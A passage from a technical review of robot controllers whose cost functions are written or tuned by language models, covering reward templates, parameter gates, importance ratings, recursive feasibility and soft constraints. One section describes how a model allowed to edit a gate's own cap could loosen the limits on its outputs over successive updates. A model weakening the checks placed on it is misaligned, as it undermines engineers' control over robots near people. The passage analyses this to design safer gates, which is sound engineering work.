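The system relied partly on the prompt to keep the model within the template. The second stage writes ordinary Python, and the prompt tells it to call only the listed functions and import only the numerical library `numpy`. One of the printed programs contains a loop, so the system evidently ran more than a list of calls. Yu and colleagues mention no parser that would reject code that breaks these rules. Lu and colleagues instead have the model return the name and parameters of each term in JSON, a text format for structured data. A program can check this data against the library of terms before it builds the cost.

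### What the template achieved in 2023

Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot's tasks included rolling over, lifting a paw and standing on two feet, and the hand's included lifting objects, turning on a faucet and opening a drawer. For each task, the model wrote ten rewards, and the optimizer ran each one 50 times.

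The system solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with about 50% for the baseline, Code as Policies. In the baseline, the model writes a program from ready-made movements, such as walking at a given speed or moving the palm to a given position. The baseline did well when a movement matched the task, as in touching an object, or when the prompt contained a similar example, as in sitting down.

Both systems confined the model to a list that engineers had written. The list of reward terms apparently worked better because the optimizer finds the joint movements itself and can combine terms into motions that nobody has programmed. The experiment doesn't compare the template with free-form reward code.

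The template-based system succeeded clearly more often than the alternatives on 11 of the 17 tasks and about as often on the rest. Once the model had written a suitable reward, the optimizer succeeded almost every time on most tasks. Results varied more for standing on two feet and setting a banana upright, which require dynamic or precise motion.

The version without the first stage completed some tasks but failed on those that needed more reasoning. Besides the missing faucet term, it often omitted the step of bringing the hand to the drawer handle. In one program for standing on two feet, it specified a level torso at 0.6 metres, twice the normal height, with the front feet lifted. The form helps because it has a blank where the model fills in the hand's position. Removing most of the rules from the prompts also reduced the success rate.

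On the real arm, the system picked up an apple in 7 of 10 attempts, picked up a puzzle cube in 7 of 10 and opened a drawer in 8 of 10. These trials also depended on a camera system that estimated where the objects were, so not every failure can be attributed to the reward.

### Templates with newer models

GPT-4's results are now mostly of historical interest. Lu and colleagues tried the template with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 11 of the 40 trials: 2 placing the eraser on the box, 3 tilting a cup, 4 pushing a box and 2 pushing a box with the eraser. The result can't be compared with the earlier 90%, because the tasks are new and the test used a competitor's version of the method, but it suggests that a stronger model can't make up for a template that doesn't suit the task.

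Lu and colleagues don't analyse these failures, but one likely cause is that the 2023 template can't change its reward over time, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledged. To place an eraser, the gripper has to hold it and later let go. In the 2023 demonstration of putting an apple in a drawer, the user supplied the stages by typing four instructions in turn.

Lu and colleagues' system also uses a template, but with a larger set of 12 terms, including ones for holding an object, touching one object with another and keeping a gap of *at least* a given size. The gap term stops penalizing the robot once the gap is large enough, whereas a term with an exact target also penalizes a gap that is too large. The model arranges the terms in stages and sets conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

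With the library, the model's first drafts succeeded in 20 of 40 simulated trials, compared with 8 of 40 without it. After the model reviewed its drafts and revised them in up to two rounds of feedback from simulated runs, they succeeded in 36 of 40. Programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 runs on a real arm with the objects moved.

The software also adds its own penalties to every stage, for high joint speeds, large contact forces and disturbing objects that the task doesn't involve. The model can't leave out these penalties, unlike the speed term in the 2023 programs. But the model lists the objects that each stage may move, and listing an object exempts it from the disturbance penalty.

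Gan and colleagues keep every term of their tracked robot's cost and let the model change only numbers. Cicek and colleagues use no template. Their model writes free-form code, but their prompt lists kinds of terms that the cost should contain, such as distance, contact and control effort.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the structure of the objective, as logical statements about how the robot should move over time, and taking the numbers from recordings of expert motions. The system discards any proposed statement that the expert motions systematically violate. The method trains a walking controller in simulation and doesn't set the cost function of an MPC, but it shows that the numbers don't have to come from the model. It also needs expert recordings, which may not exist for a new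 request.

### Requests outside the template

Engineers have to write the template in advance, so they must foresee what people will ask for. Yu and colleagues wrote 11 kinds of residual for the four-legged robot and 5 for the hand, with a separate description form for each robot. They note that every new body shape needs another form. Adding even one term requires a formula, a weight that suits the existing weights, and an entry in the prompt.

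A fixed template serves users poorly when they ask for something that the engineers didn't foresee. The prompts in the 2023 system require a complete description whatever the request, forbid additions to the form and tell the model to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value. A model that follows these rules always produces a valid reward, even for an instruction that the template can't express. The robot then does the nearest thing that the template allows, and nobody learns that part of the request is missing.

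For example, the description form offers only four compass directions, although the function in the second stage accepts any angle. A user who asks the robot to face north-east will probably get north or east. In the drawer demonstration, the user asked the hand to release the apple and move away. The template has no term for opening the fingers or increasing a distance, so the model used one that pulls the palm towards its resting position. That was a sensible substitute, but it replaced all the earlier terms, including the one that kept the drawer open.

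In the passing example, suppose someone says, "Pass behind her, not in front." The template has terms for clearance and for deviation from the path, but none for which side the robot passes on. The model might raise the target clearance from 2 to 3 metres. With equal weights, the robot then passes at 1.5 metres instead of 1, possibly still in front of her. Because the robot's behaviour has changed, the speaker may well believe that it understood.

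The same problem can arise without a prompt. In *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a neural network trained on demonstrated tasks converts an instruction into weights for an MPC's cost function. The network tends to output weights similar to those for the demonstrated tasks, even when the instruction describes an unfamiliar one.

A familiar motion is usually less dangerous than a newly invented one, except when the template cannot express a precaution in the request. For example, if someone tells the robot to go to the kitchen but stay where a nervous visitor can see it, a template with a goal term and no visibility term will send it to the kitchen by the shortest route.

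### Reporting that a request does not fit

The correct response to every task in the 2023 experiment was a motion, so the 90% success rate doesn't measure how the system handles requests it should decline. *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) includes such requests. In it, a language model moves a gripper around a tabletop and can end an attempt by declaring the instruction "blocked", if obstacles close every path to a necessary step, or "undefined", if it mentions an object that isn't there.

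A cost template also needs a way to handle instructions that are physically possible and mention only existing objects but require a term that the library lacks. The designer can add a field to the model's reply that lists every part of the instruction with no matching term. If the list isn't empty, the software keeps the old cost in force and asks the user whether to carry out the rest. The designer also has to remove the rules that require the model to guess, since they conflict with the new field.

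The model still writes the list, so it can omit a gap or include one that doesn't exist. Testing it with requests from outside the template would show how often this happens. Software can catch some gaps more reliably if the prompt allows the model to name the term it needs. If the reply names `side_of_person` and the library has no such term, the parser can report with certainty that the term is missing. Engineers can use a record of these names to decide what to add next.

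Reading the new objective back to the user can also reveal a gap. In their system for cars, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues have the model restate the intended behaviour and then explain its changes in everyday language. However, the reply format has no place for an objective that the terms can't express. The model also writes the explanation, so the explanation could describe passing behind the person when the model has only raised the clearance. If ordinary software writes the message from the values in the template, the user reads "target clearance: 3 metres, previously 2" and can see that it doesn't mention passing behind her.

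## Setting limits on the numbers the model may change

Even with a cost template, the language model can still choose a clearance weight close to zero or a target of 1,000 metres. A gate can stop both by comparing each number with a limit. Gan and colleagues built a gate into the controller of their stair-climbing rescue robot and published its default settings, so readers can calculate how much a single reply can change.

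### The gate on a stair-climbing robot

The language model may change 17 numbers. Five are weights that determine how closely the robot follows its planned forward position, height, pitch and flipper angles. Three are penalties that discourage departures from the planned speeds of the tracks and flippers. Four are gains in a simple feedback law that gives the optimizer suggested flipper movements. The other five are the reference speed, the lowest and highest permitted speeds, a cap and a smoothing factor.

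When an operator types an instruction, the software sends it to the model (Qwen-Plus) together with the current parameters, a short history of the robot's motion, and a description of each parameter and of the optimization problem. The model returns new values in JSON, and the software ignores any entry outside the editable set. For a current value c and a proposed value p, the gate then calculates:

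```
clip      a   = min(max(p, low), high)
cap       b   = c + min(max(a − c, −0.18), 0.18)
smooth    new = 0.2·c + 0.8·b
```

The clip keeps the proposed value within the allowed range, and the cap limits how far one reply can move the parameter. Smoothing then applies 80% of the remaining step. If the current value is within the range, the new value will be too, because it lies between the current value and the clipped proposal.

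Before smoothing, the software also checks that the lowest speed is below the highest and that the weights are positive. Checking each speed against its own range can't guarantee the first condition. If both speeds may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 metres per second, a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.2 each pass, but no speed satisfies both. Gan and colleagues don't say what happens when a check fails. The simplest safe response is to discard the model's whole reply and keep the old parameters.

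In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), a trained neural network sets the weights, and the system keeps each one between two positive limits. The paper explains that arbitrary weights can make the optimization problem numerically unstable or give it a cost function that falls without limit.

The gate checks whether a new value is in range, not whether the change does what the operator asked. If the operator asks for a gentler descent and the model lowers the pitch weight instead of raising it, the gate still accepts the new value as long as it is in range.

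### What the experiments measured

In simulation, Gan and colleagues compared the adaptive controller with the same controller under fixed parameters and with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Each crossed a single block, climbed stairs and descended stairs, three times per terrain. The scores combine the largest tilt, the fastest rotation and the hardest acceleration on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Averaging the published scores gives:

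| Terrain | Adaptive | Fixed parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single block | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Stairs up | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Stairs down | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Overall, the adaptive controller scored 42% better than the fixed one. Almost all of the net gain came from descending stairs, because the improvement in climbing them roughly cancelled the loss on the single block. Gan and colleagues describe the fixed controller as slightly better on the block, where the adaptive controller tilted less but rotated faster. With three runs per terrain and no published spread, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

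Gan and colleagues report no run in which the model changed the parameters without the gate, so they did not measure the gate's protective effect. They also don't report how often the gate altered a proposal. The model may never have proposed anything dangerous, or the gate may have stopped several bad changes or held back good ones. Running the same proposals with and without the gate in simulation, including some deliberately bad ones, would help distinguish these cases.

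### One cap for parameters of different sizes

With a cap of 0.18 and a smoothing factor of 0.8, a parameter can move by at most 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.144 per update, unless the software rescales the parameters first. Gan and colleagues describe no rescaling. The same 0.144 is a tiny change for some parameters and an enormous one for others:

| Parameter | Default | Highest value after one update | Change |
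|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch weight | 15 | 15.144 | +1% |
| Forward-position weight | 3 | 3.144 | +5% |
| Height weight | 0.5 | 0.644 | +29% |
| Reference speed | 0.30 m/s | 0.444 m/s | +48% |
| Penalty on flipper speeds | 0.02 | 0.164 | 8 times |
| Penalty on forward speed | 0.001 | 0.145 | 145 times |

Raising the pitch weight from 15 to 30 takes at least 105 updates. The controller updates its parameters only after a new instruction, so an operator would have to give at least 105 instructions.

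The penalty on forward speed, however, can grow 145-fold in a single update. By default, a deviation of 0.3 metres per second adds 0.00009 to the cost of a step, which is negligible next to the 0.03 for being 10 centimetres out of position. After one update, the same deviation can add 0.013, enough to compete with one of the main goals. Lowering the penalty by 0.144 would make it negative, and only the range or the positivity check prevents this.

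If the software does rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1, the same settings let a parameter move by up to 14.4% of its range per update, so it could cross the whole range in about seven updates. That would be much more sensible, and the large gain on the stairs may mean that the software does something like this. The gain could also mean that small changes to a few sensitive parameters were enough.

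Limits have to be scaled to each parameter. For a weight, the easiest way to do this is to apply the clip, the cap and the smoothing to its logarithm. With a cap of 25% per update, any weight can then double in four updates, whether it starts at 15 or at 0.001, and no weight can reach zero. Speeds and distances can keep absolute caps, but each needs a separate cap in its own unit.

Capping how far each parameter may move per update isn't enough if the cap is large relative to the parameter's range. In *SRL-MPC* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts three numbers in a navigation controller. The path weight may range from 0.01 to 1 and change by at most 0.5 per update. The weight on control effort may range from 0.1 to 10 with the same cap, and the safety distance from 0.2 to 1 metre with a cap of 0.1 metre. Crossing the full range takes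 at least eight updates for the safety distance and twenty for the effort weight, but only two for the path weight. A single update can raise the path weight from 0.01 to 0.51, a 51-fold increase.

A cap on each update limits the speed of change only if updates are rare. In Baumann and colleagues' car, one call to the model compares about two seconds of driving data with the passenger's wishes, and a second call changes the parameters if they don't match. If this check ran automatically every ten seconds, 105 updates would take less than 18 minutes, without anyone typing an instruction. The gate therefore also needs a minimum time between updates. Retuning on board makes a gate more necessary, because Baumann and colleagues found that small models that fit on the car performed much worse than GPT-4o before further training on examples written by GPT-4o.

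### Keeping the gate's settings out of the editable set

The cap and the smoothing factor in the editable set may be the gate's own settings, or they may apply only to the robot's commands. If they are the gate's settings, the model can loosen the gate by changing them.

It could not do so in one reply, because the cap also limits changes to itself. But each update can raise the cap by 80% of its current value, first from 0.18 to 0.324 and then to 0.583. If the cap's own range permits this, the pitch weight can double in 8 updates instead of 105. The model could also block nearly all changes by accident. Two updates that lower the cap as far as allowed would shrink it from 0.18 to 0.0072, and for the next few instructions the robot would hardly respond, even to a request to be more careful.

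A gate limits the model's output only if the model can't change the gate. The gate's ranges, caps, smoothing factor and minimum interval belong in a configuration that the program reading the model's replies cannot write to. If it is useful to let the model adjust the cap on the robot's commands, that adjustable cap needs a different name and a separate variable from the gate's own caps.

The model can also change the robot's minimum and maximum permitted speeds, so the only speed limit that engineers control is the highest value the model may set for the maximum. Gan and colleagues don't publish that value.

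### Limits on ratios and one-sided limits

In the example of the robot passing a person, the clearance in metres is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the clearance weight divided by the path weight. If the gate keeps r between 1/3 and 3, the robot passes at 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Limiting each weight separately restricts r much less. If both weights start at 1 and each may vary between 1/3 and 3, the model can raise one while lowering the other, so r can range from 1/9 to 9. The cost function alone would then allow clearances from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, and only the hard constraint would keep the robot at least 0.5 metres away. The simplest remedy is to fix the path weight at 1 and let the model change only the clearance weight.

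The same applies to targets. With a target of T metres instead of 2, the clearance is rT/(1 + r). If the target may be between 1.5 and 3 metres and the ratio r between 1 and 3, the lowest permitted values together give a clearance of only 0.75 metres, even though each range seems cautious on its own. Engineers have to work out the worst combination, or run proposed parameters in simulation before the robot uses them.

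If the target stays at 2 metres, a range for r from 1 to 3 gives clearances between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. Unlike the range from 1/3 to 3, this one excludes values below the default. The model can still respond to "she is nervous around robots", but if it misreads the sentence and tries to lower the weight, the robot keeps its normal distance. The drawback is that nobody can tell the robot to pass closer, even where a metre is unnecessarily wide.

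The lower limit should be the engineers' default rather than the current value. If it were the current value, each cautious instruction would permanently raise the minimum, and after a few the robot could no longer return to normal.

A one-sided limit also works only if moving the parameter in one direction is reliably safer, which isn't true of some parameters. In the car system that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues published in 2026, the prompt describes a higher penalty on acceleration and braking as "smoother but less reactive". Raising the penalty makes the ride more comfortable but discourages hard braking, so a weight like this needs both an upper and a lower limit.

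A cautious instruction can also improve one aspect of safety and worsen another. In the earlier corridor simulations by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, "Drive carefully" reduced the average speed from 2.49 to 1.38 metres per second. But the smallest distance to a pedestrian also fell, from 0.22 to 0.15 metres on average, because the robot stayed closer to its path through the middle of the corridor. A one-sided limit on speed would have allowed this, and only a limit on clearance would have kept the robot further from pedestrians.

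### Importance ratings instead of weights

A gate corrects numbers after the model has written them. The designer can also give the model fewer numbers to choose from. Language models are unreliable at choosing numerical weights, so Martinez-Baselga and colleagues have the model in their navigation robot rate the importance of each cost term as a whole number from 0 to 10. The software then divides each rating by the mean of all ratings to get the weight.

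Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested six instructions ten times each. Five, including "Be faster" and "Take more distance to humans", produced the right changes every time. "Be smoother" worked in 8 of 10 trials. In the other two, the model correctly raised the ratings for acceleration and turning but raised those for following the path even more. For example, if all five ratings start at 5 and the model raises acceleration and turning to 6 and the two path terms to 8, the mean rises to 6.6, and the weight on acceleration falls from 1 (5/5) to 0.91 (6/6.6). The researchers suggest repeating the instruction or being more specific. The software could also compare the weights before and after the change and report that the penalty on acceleration has fallen.

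If every term in the cost has a rating, dividing by the mean scales all the weights equally and doesn't affect which motion has the lowest cost. The division matters when some terms have no rating. In the 2026 car system, the planner adds a very large penalty, which the model can't change, to any trajectory whose predicted collision probability exceeds 5%. Without the division, the model could make this penalty count for less by rating all the other terms at 10.

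The software for the car also multiplies each result by a nominal weight that an expert chose for that term, so the limits are relative to the nominal weights. With six ratings between 1 and 10, a weight can range from about 0.12 times its nominal value, when its rating is 1 and the rest are 10, to 4 times that value, when its rating is 10 and the rest are 1.

The paper's text gives a scale from 1 to 10, but the printed prompt allows 0, which would remove even the adjustable term that penalizes lower collision risks. The program that reads the reply therefore has to reject zeros. The ratings also affect one another through their mean. If all six are 5 and the model raises only the one for smooth acceleration to 10, the other five weights each fall by 14%. A passenger who asks for a smoother ride would then get a slightly weaker collision term. Engineers can avoid this by excluding the collision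 term from the mean.

Neither system uses ratings for quantities such as the reference speed. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues found that the model chooses reasonable values for them directly, because they have a physical meaning. The physical meaning also makes their limits easier to set, since an engineer can justify a maximum of 1.5 metres per second more easily than a maximum rating of 7.

### Directions instead of numbers

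In ChatMPC, an instruction can mean only "lower", "unchanged" or "higher" for each parameter, and the software determines the size of the step, so the language model never writes a parameter value. *Chat-Driven Reconfiguration of Model Predictive Control* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Maestre, 2025) describes the current version, which extends a simpler design from 2024. In the paper's first experiment, a simulated robot has to avoid a vase and a toy. A small language model converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier compares it with sample sentences to choose one of four changes: more or less distance from the vase, or more or less from the toy.

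For each obstacle, a parameter θ limits how quickly the robot may approach. Let h be the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the square of the safety margin. In one step, h may not shrink by more than the fraction θ, which starts at 0.4, or 40%. The instruction "Separate from the vase" lowers θ for the vase, so the robot approaches it more slowly and makes a wider detour. In two layouts, the robot moved further from the vase after this instruction and closer to the toy after "You don't have to be so careful about the toy."

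In one place, Miyaoka and colleagues write that a higher θ makes the robot more cautious, which contradicts both the formula and their table of sample sentences. If the software had the same error, every request for more distance would bring the robot closer, so testing each direction once would reveal it. A language model that writes its own numbers may pass the same test and still get the sign wrong later.

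Parameters still need a permitted range even when the model has a small vocabulary. The published step size is 2. Adding or subtracting 2 would take θ outside its valid range at the first instruction, so the software presumably multiplies or divides by 2, a variant that Miyaoka and colleagues recommend for positive parameters. Two requests to approach the toy would then raise θ from 0.4 to 1.6, although the safety guarantee holds only up to 1. With the experiment's safety margin of 0.5, this value would allow the robot's next step to end on the obstacle from any distance above about 0.82. Miyaoka and colleagues don't describe any step that keeps θ from exceeding 1.

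The step becomes smaller whenever the user changes direction, because this suggests that the last change went too far. Suppose that the person in the passing example wants a clearance of 1.4 metres, give or take 5 centimetres, and that an instruction first doubles or halves r. Each reversal replaces the factor by its square root:

| Instruction | Ratio r | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1.00 m |
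| "More distance" | 2 | 1.33 m |
| "More distance" | 4 | 1.60 m |
| "Closer" | 2.83 | 1.48 m |
| "Closer" | 2 | 1.33 m |
| "More distance" | 2.38 | 1.41 m |

Miyaoka and colleagues prove that their updates converge on the user's preferred value, and that the number of instructions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The proof assumes that the user has one fixed preference and always asks for a change in the right direction, and that the classifier interprets every instruction correctly. They leave contradictory, ambiguous and unsafe instructions to future research. Also, once the step shrinks, it never grows again. After five reversals in the passing example, an instruction changes r by only about 2%, so a new user who wants a very different value would have to repeat the request dozens of times. Resetting the step for each new user would solve this, and a fixed range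 would keep the larger steps safe.

In their second experiment, the driver of a simulated car can report an obstacle that the sensors have missed, but only as "left front", "front" or "right front". Each report places a virtual obstacle with a radius of 4 metres in that direction. In both test cases, the car hit the unseen obstacle without the report and avoided it with one. Allowing reports only to add obstacles is cautious, but it means that the driver has no report for removing one announced by mistake.

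### From a bounded error to a bounded disturbance

Limits on parameters also bear on the template for a stability proof that Du and Chan propose. They split the model's parameters θ into the ideal values θ* and an error δ:

```
θ = θ* + δ
P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)      large errors are improbable
‖Δu‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖           the action changes by at most L times the error
```

The second line assumes a function β that limits how often the error exceeds any given size ε. The third assumes a constant L that limits how sharply the controller's action u changes with the parameters. A wrong parameter then has the same effect as a limited disturbance to the action, such as a gust of wind. If the controller with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable, meaning that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations, the robot's deviation stays limited too. The limit grows with the size of the error and with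 the time between calls to the model. These assumptions must still be proved for each system, which is why Du and Chan don't call the argument a theorem.

A gate can help with the second line. Nobody knows β for a particular language model, and Du and Chan allow for very large errors that are rare but not rare enough to ignore. But if the gate keeps r between 1 and 3, and the ideal value is also in that range, the error can't exceed 2. In this range, the clearance changes by at most 0.5 metres per unit of r, so the formula limits the error in clearance to 1 metre. The actual worst case is 0.5 metres, the difference between clearances of 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

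The sensitivity L depends on the size of the weights. If both weights are 1, raising the clearance weight by 0.008 moves the robot by 4 millimetres. If both are 0.001, the same increase multiplies r by 9 and moves the robot by 80 centimetres. An absolute limit on the error therefore gives little protection when the weights can become tiny, which is another reason to use relative limits and a positive minimum.

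Sometimes no finite L exists. When the optimizer scores passing a person on the left almost the same as passing on the right, a tiny change in a weight can make it switch sides, and the steering command jumps. The gate can't prevent this by making the steps smaller. Engineers can add a penalty for abandoning the previous plan, so that the robot changes sides only when the other side is clearly better.

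Unlike a gust of wind, a wrong parameter stays in force until the next successful call and affects every person the robot meets in the meantime. There may also be no ideal value θ*, since two people in the same corridor can want different clearances. A controller that is stable under each set of parameters can become unstable when it switches quickly between them, so the cap, the smoothing and the minimum interval between updates also matter for stability.

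The argument also relies on the optimizer always returning an action. Changing a speed limit or safety margin can leave the optimizer with no plan that satisfies its constraints, either immediately or a few cycles later, unless the design guarantees what control engineers call recursive feasibility.

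## Keeping hard constraints out of the model's reach

Because MPC keeps the constraints separate from the cost function, the software can take the cost function from the language model and the constraints from a file that only engineers can edit. Even an absurd cost function can then only change how the controller ranks plans that satisfy the constraints. However, the robot also needs such a plan in every later cycle, and the constraints alone don't guarantee that one will exist.

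### How a robot can run out of safe plans

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its controller plans over a horizon of only half a second, which is 1 metre at that speed. The forbidden zone around a person begins 1.5 metres ahead of the robot. Driving on at full speed satisfies every constraint within the horizon, so the solver may choose it. Half a second later, the zone is 0.5 metres away and the robot can't stop in time. The constraint was in force throughout, but the horizon was too short for it to make the robot brake early enough.

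A controller is recursively feasible if having an admissible plan in one cycle guarantees that one will exist in the next. Engineers usually achieve this with a terminal set, a set of states in which a simple known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Every plan must end in that set. For a wheeled robot among stationary obstacles, the terminal set could be all states in which the robot stands still in a permitted place.

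Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the standard proof in a few lines. Suppose that the solver has found a plan of N actions that ends in the terminal set S:

```
plan at step k            u_0, u_1, ..., u_(N−1)       ends in S
the robot applies u_0
candidate at step k+1     u_1, ..., u_(N−1), u_f       u_f keeps it in S
```

The candidate is the rest of the old plan plus one extra action, u_f, from the simple controller. The old actions already satisfied the constraints in the old plan, and the extra action satisfies them by the definition of S, so the next cycle has at least one admissible plan. The solver may return a different one, but that plan must also end in S, so the same argument applies again.

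The proof relies on the prediction model, the constraints and the terminal set, but not on the cost function, so the software can replace the cost function between any two cycles without affecting the guarantee. Changing a speed limit or a safety margin can invalidate the guarantee, because the rest of the old plan may violate the new value. Letting the language model edit a speed bound is therefore riskier than letting it edit a cost weight.

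A small terminal set makes the robot slow. If every plan has to end at a standstill half a second ahead, the robot can never drive faster than 0.5 metres per second, because it can't stop from a higher speed in that time. Engineers can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computation, or enlarge the terminal set to include every moving state from which the robot still has room to brake.

### A car and a robot arm with a safety value

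Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, use the largest possible terminal set. They designed their method for robots in which a language model turns a command into a cost function and engineers define the constraints. For each state x, they compute a safety value:

```
V(x) = the largest, over all ways of driving on from x, of
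       the smallest margin to the forbidden zone at any later time
```

The robot can stay out of the forbidden zone forever if and only if V(x) is zero or more. In the braking example, V is the distance to the zone minus the braking distance, or 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 metres, so the robot is already too close to avoid entering the zone. The controller requires V to be at least zero at the end of every plan.

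The test used a simulated car with four state variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), which had to reach a goal among obstacles within 2 seconds. The comparison controller had the same obstacle constraints but no condition on V.

| Planning horizon | Success with the condition on V | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 80% |
| 0.2 s | 100% | 90% |
| 0.4 s | 99% | 98% |

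The condition helps most when the controller has a short prediction horizon, but it also makes the car drive slightly more cautiously. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds, the controller with the condition achieved a lower cost than the one without it in only 46% of trials.

In the second test, a simulated Kuka arm carried a cup of coffee past an obstacle. The controller with the condition succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, and the one without it in 3 of 15. Without the condition, the controller headed directly for the goal and reached states from which it could no longer avoid the obstacle. A plain obstacle constraint with a short horizon can therefore give very little protection.

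The arm still failed in 4 of 15 trials with the condition. For the car, Wang, Jordana and colleagues computed V on a grid of 3.75 million points. The arm's state has 12 numbers, so a grid with 50 values for each would need more than 10^20 points. They instead trained a neural network to approximate V for the arm, and they acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee when V is learned.

They also state that the arrangement keeps the robot within its constraints even if the language model hallucinates or is attacked. Their experiments don't test this, because the cost function in both experiments was only the distance to the goal. The claim rests on the proof, which assumes an exact V and no disturbances.

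### What a bad cost can still do

A robot can satisfy every constraint and still do nothing useful. If the language model writes a cost function that gives every plan the same value, the robot may stand still or wander about, and neither violates a constraint.

A bad cost can also make the motion unstable. In classical MPC, engineers choose a cost that is lowest at the desired state and show that the total falls from one cycle to the next, so the robot settles there. This argument fails for an arbitrary cost, and the robot could swing between two admissible positions forever. Hirt, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024) faced a similar problem in *Safe and Stable Closed-Loop Learning for Neural-Network-Supported Model Predictive Control*, where they used a neural network as the cost function. They found the flexibility useful but concluded that it needs extra safeguards, especially for stability.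 Their method therefore tests candidate settings one by one and uses the results to avoid those likely to be unstable. A robot can't run such repeated trials each time somebody gives it a new instruction.

In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) let a learning algorithm adjust the cost function of a simulated humanoid's controller but keep constraints on the joint angles, the distance between the feet and the point where each foot presses on the ground. Their general method also lets the algorithm adjust the prediction model. The recursive feasibility proof depends on that model, so designers who want to keep the guarantee should not let the language model edit the prediction model.

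### The conditions behind the guarantee

Brunke and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. The most important assumption in the recursive feasibility proof is that the robot ends up where the controller's model predicted. If a wheel slips, the robot may reach a state from which the rest of the old plan breaks a constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even small errors in the assumptions can leave the solver with no admissible plan when the robot most needs one.

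Engineers can allow for errors whose maximum size is known. In tube-based MPC, which Brunke and colleagues describe, the optimizer plans with tighter constraints than the robot has to satisfy, and a second controller keeps the robot close to the plan. If the real distance to a person can be up to 0.2 metres smaller than the predicted one, the optimizer must plan for at least 0.7 metres to guarantee 0.5. If nobody knows the largest possible error, engineers can settle for a constraint that holds with a stated probability.

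Perception has to be correct too, because the optimizer has no constraint for a person the sensors miss. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used a twelve-camera tracking system to locate the robot in their laboratory tests with four pedestrians. A robot in a hospital corridor has to rely on its own sensors, and a trolley or door may hide people from them.

People also complicate the terminal set. A stationary robot is safe among walls, but a person can walk into it, so no controller can guarantee that everyone will stay 0.5 metres away. A realistic guarantee is that the robot will stop before anybody touches it, and even this requires an assumption about how fast people move.

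The solver also has to return an admissible plan before the cycle ends. The plan doesn't have to be optimal, because the proof works with any admissible one. A generated cost function with sudden jumps or enormous values can prevent the solver from finding a plan in time, even if one exists.

The proof suggests a fallback. If the solver fails, the robot can carry out the next action of its previous plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) build this into their algorithm in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. When the algorithm can't find a full-length plan, it searches for a shorter one that reaches the terminal set by the time the last successful plan would have. If failures continue past that time, the simple controller for the terminal set takes over. The fallback needs no cost function, so a bad cost can't disable it as long as it runs independently of the solver. It still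 depends on accurate predictions, and a person who steps out unexpectedly may require an emergency stop.

### Soft constraints

Engineers often replace hard constraints with soft ones because a hard constraint can leave the solver with no plan. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) describes this as common practice in MPC. If a gust pushes a drone 2 centimetres into a forbidden zone, a controller with a hard constraint has no admissible plan, but one with a soft constraint can still compute a way out.

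An optimizer can violate a soft constraint if doing so lowers the rest of the cost by more than the penalty. A language model that writes the rest of the cost can therefore weaken the constraint without changing it.

Suppose that in the example of the robot passing a person, the model has left out the clearance term, so the cost is w·d². The engineers have replaced the condition d ≥ 0.5 with a penalty of 10 per metre of violation:

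```
minimize     w·d² + 10·max(0, 0.5 − d)
```

Below 0.5 metres, the derivative is 2wd − 10, which is zero at d = 5/w. If w = 1, this would be 5 metres, far outside the range where the penalty applies, so the cost keeps falling as d increases to 0.5 metres, and the robot passes at exactly that distance. If w = 100, the minimum is at 0.05 metres, and the robot almost touches the person. The table also includes a squared penalty, 10·max(0, 0.5 − d)², which engineers often use because it is smooth.

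| Path weight w | Hard constraint | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.45 m |
| 10 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.25 m |
| 20 | 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0.17 m |
| 100 | 0.50 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |

Multiplying the whole cost by 100 moves the robot from 0.5 metres to 0.05 metres under a soft constraint, but has no effect under a hard one, where only the ratios between the cost's terms matter. A language model could easily make such a change by accident, for example by writing a distance in centimetres.

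The linear penalty works exactly like a hard constraint until w exceeds 10. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) gives the general rule for convex problems, roughly those with a bowl-shaped cost and no separate valleys. The penalty per unit of violation must exceed the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. In the example, the cost at the limit has a slope of 2w × 0.5 = w, so the multiplier is w and the penalty of 10 is sufficient for any w below 10. A squared penalty never meets this condition when the multiplier is positive, because its slope is zero at the limit and a small violation adds almost no penalty.

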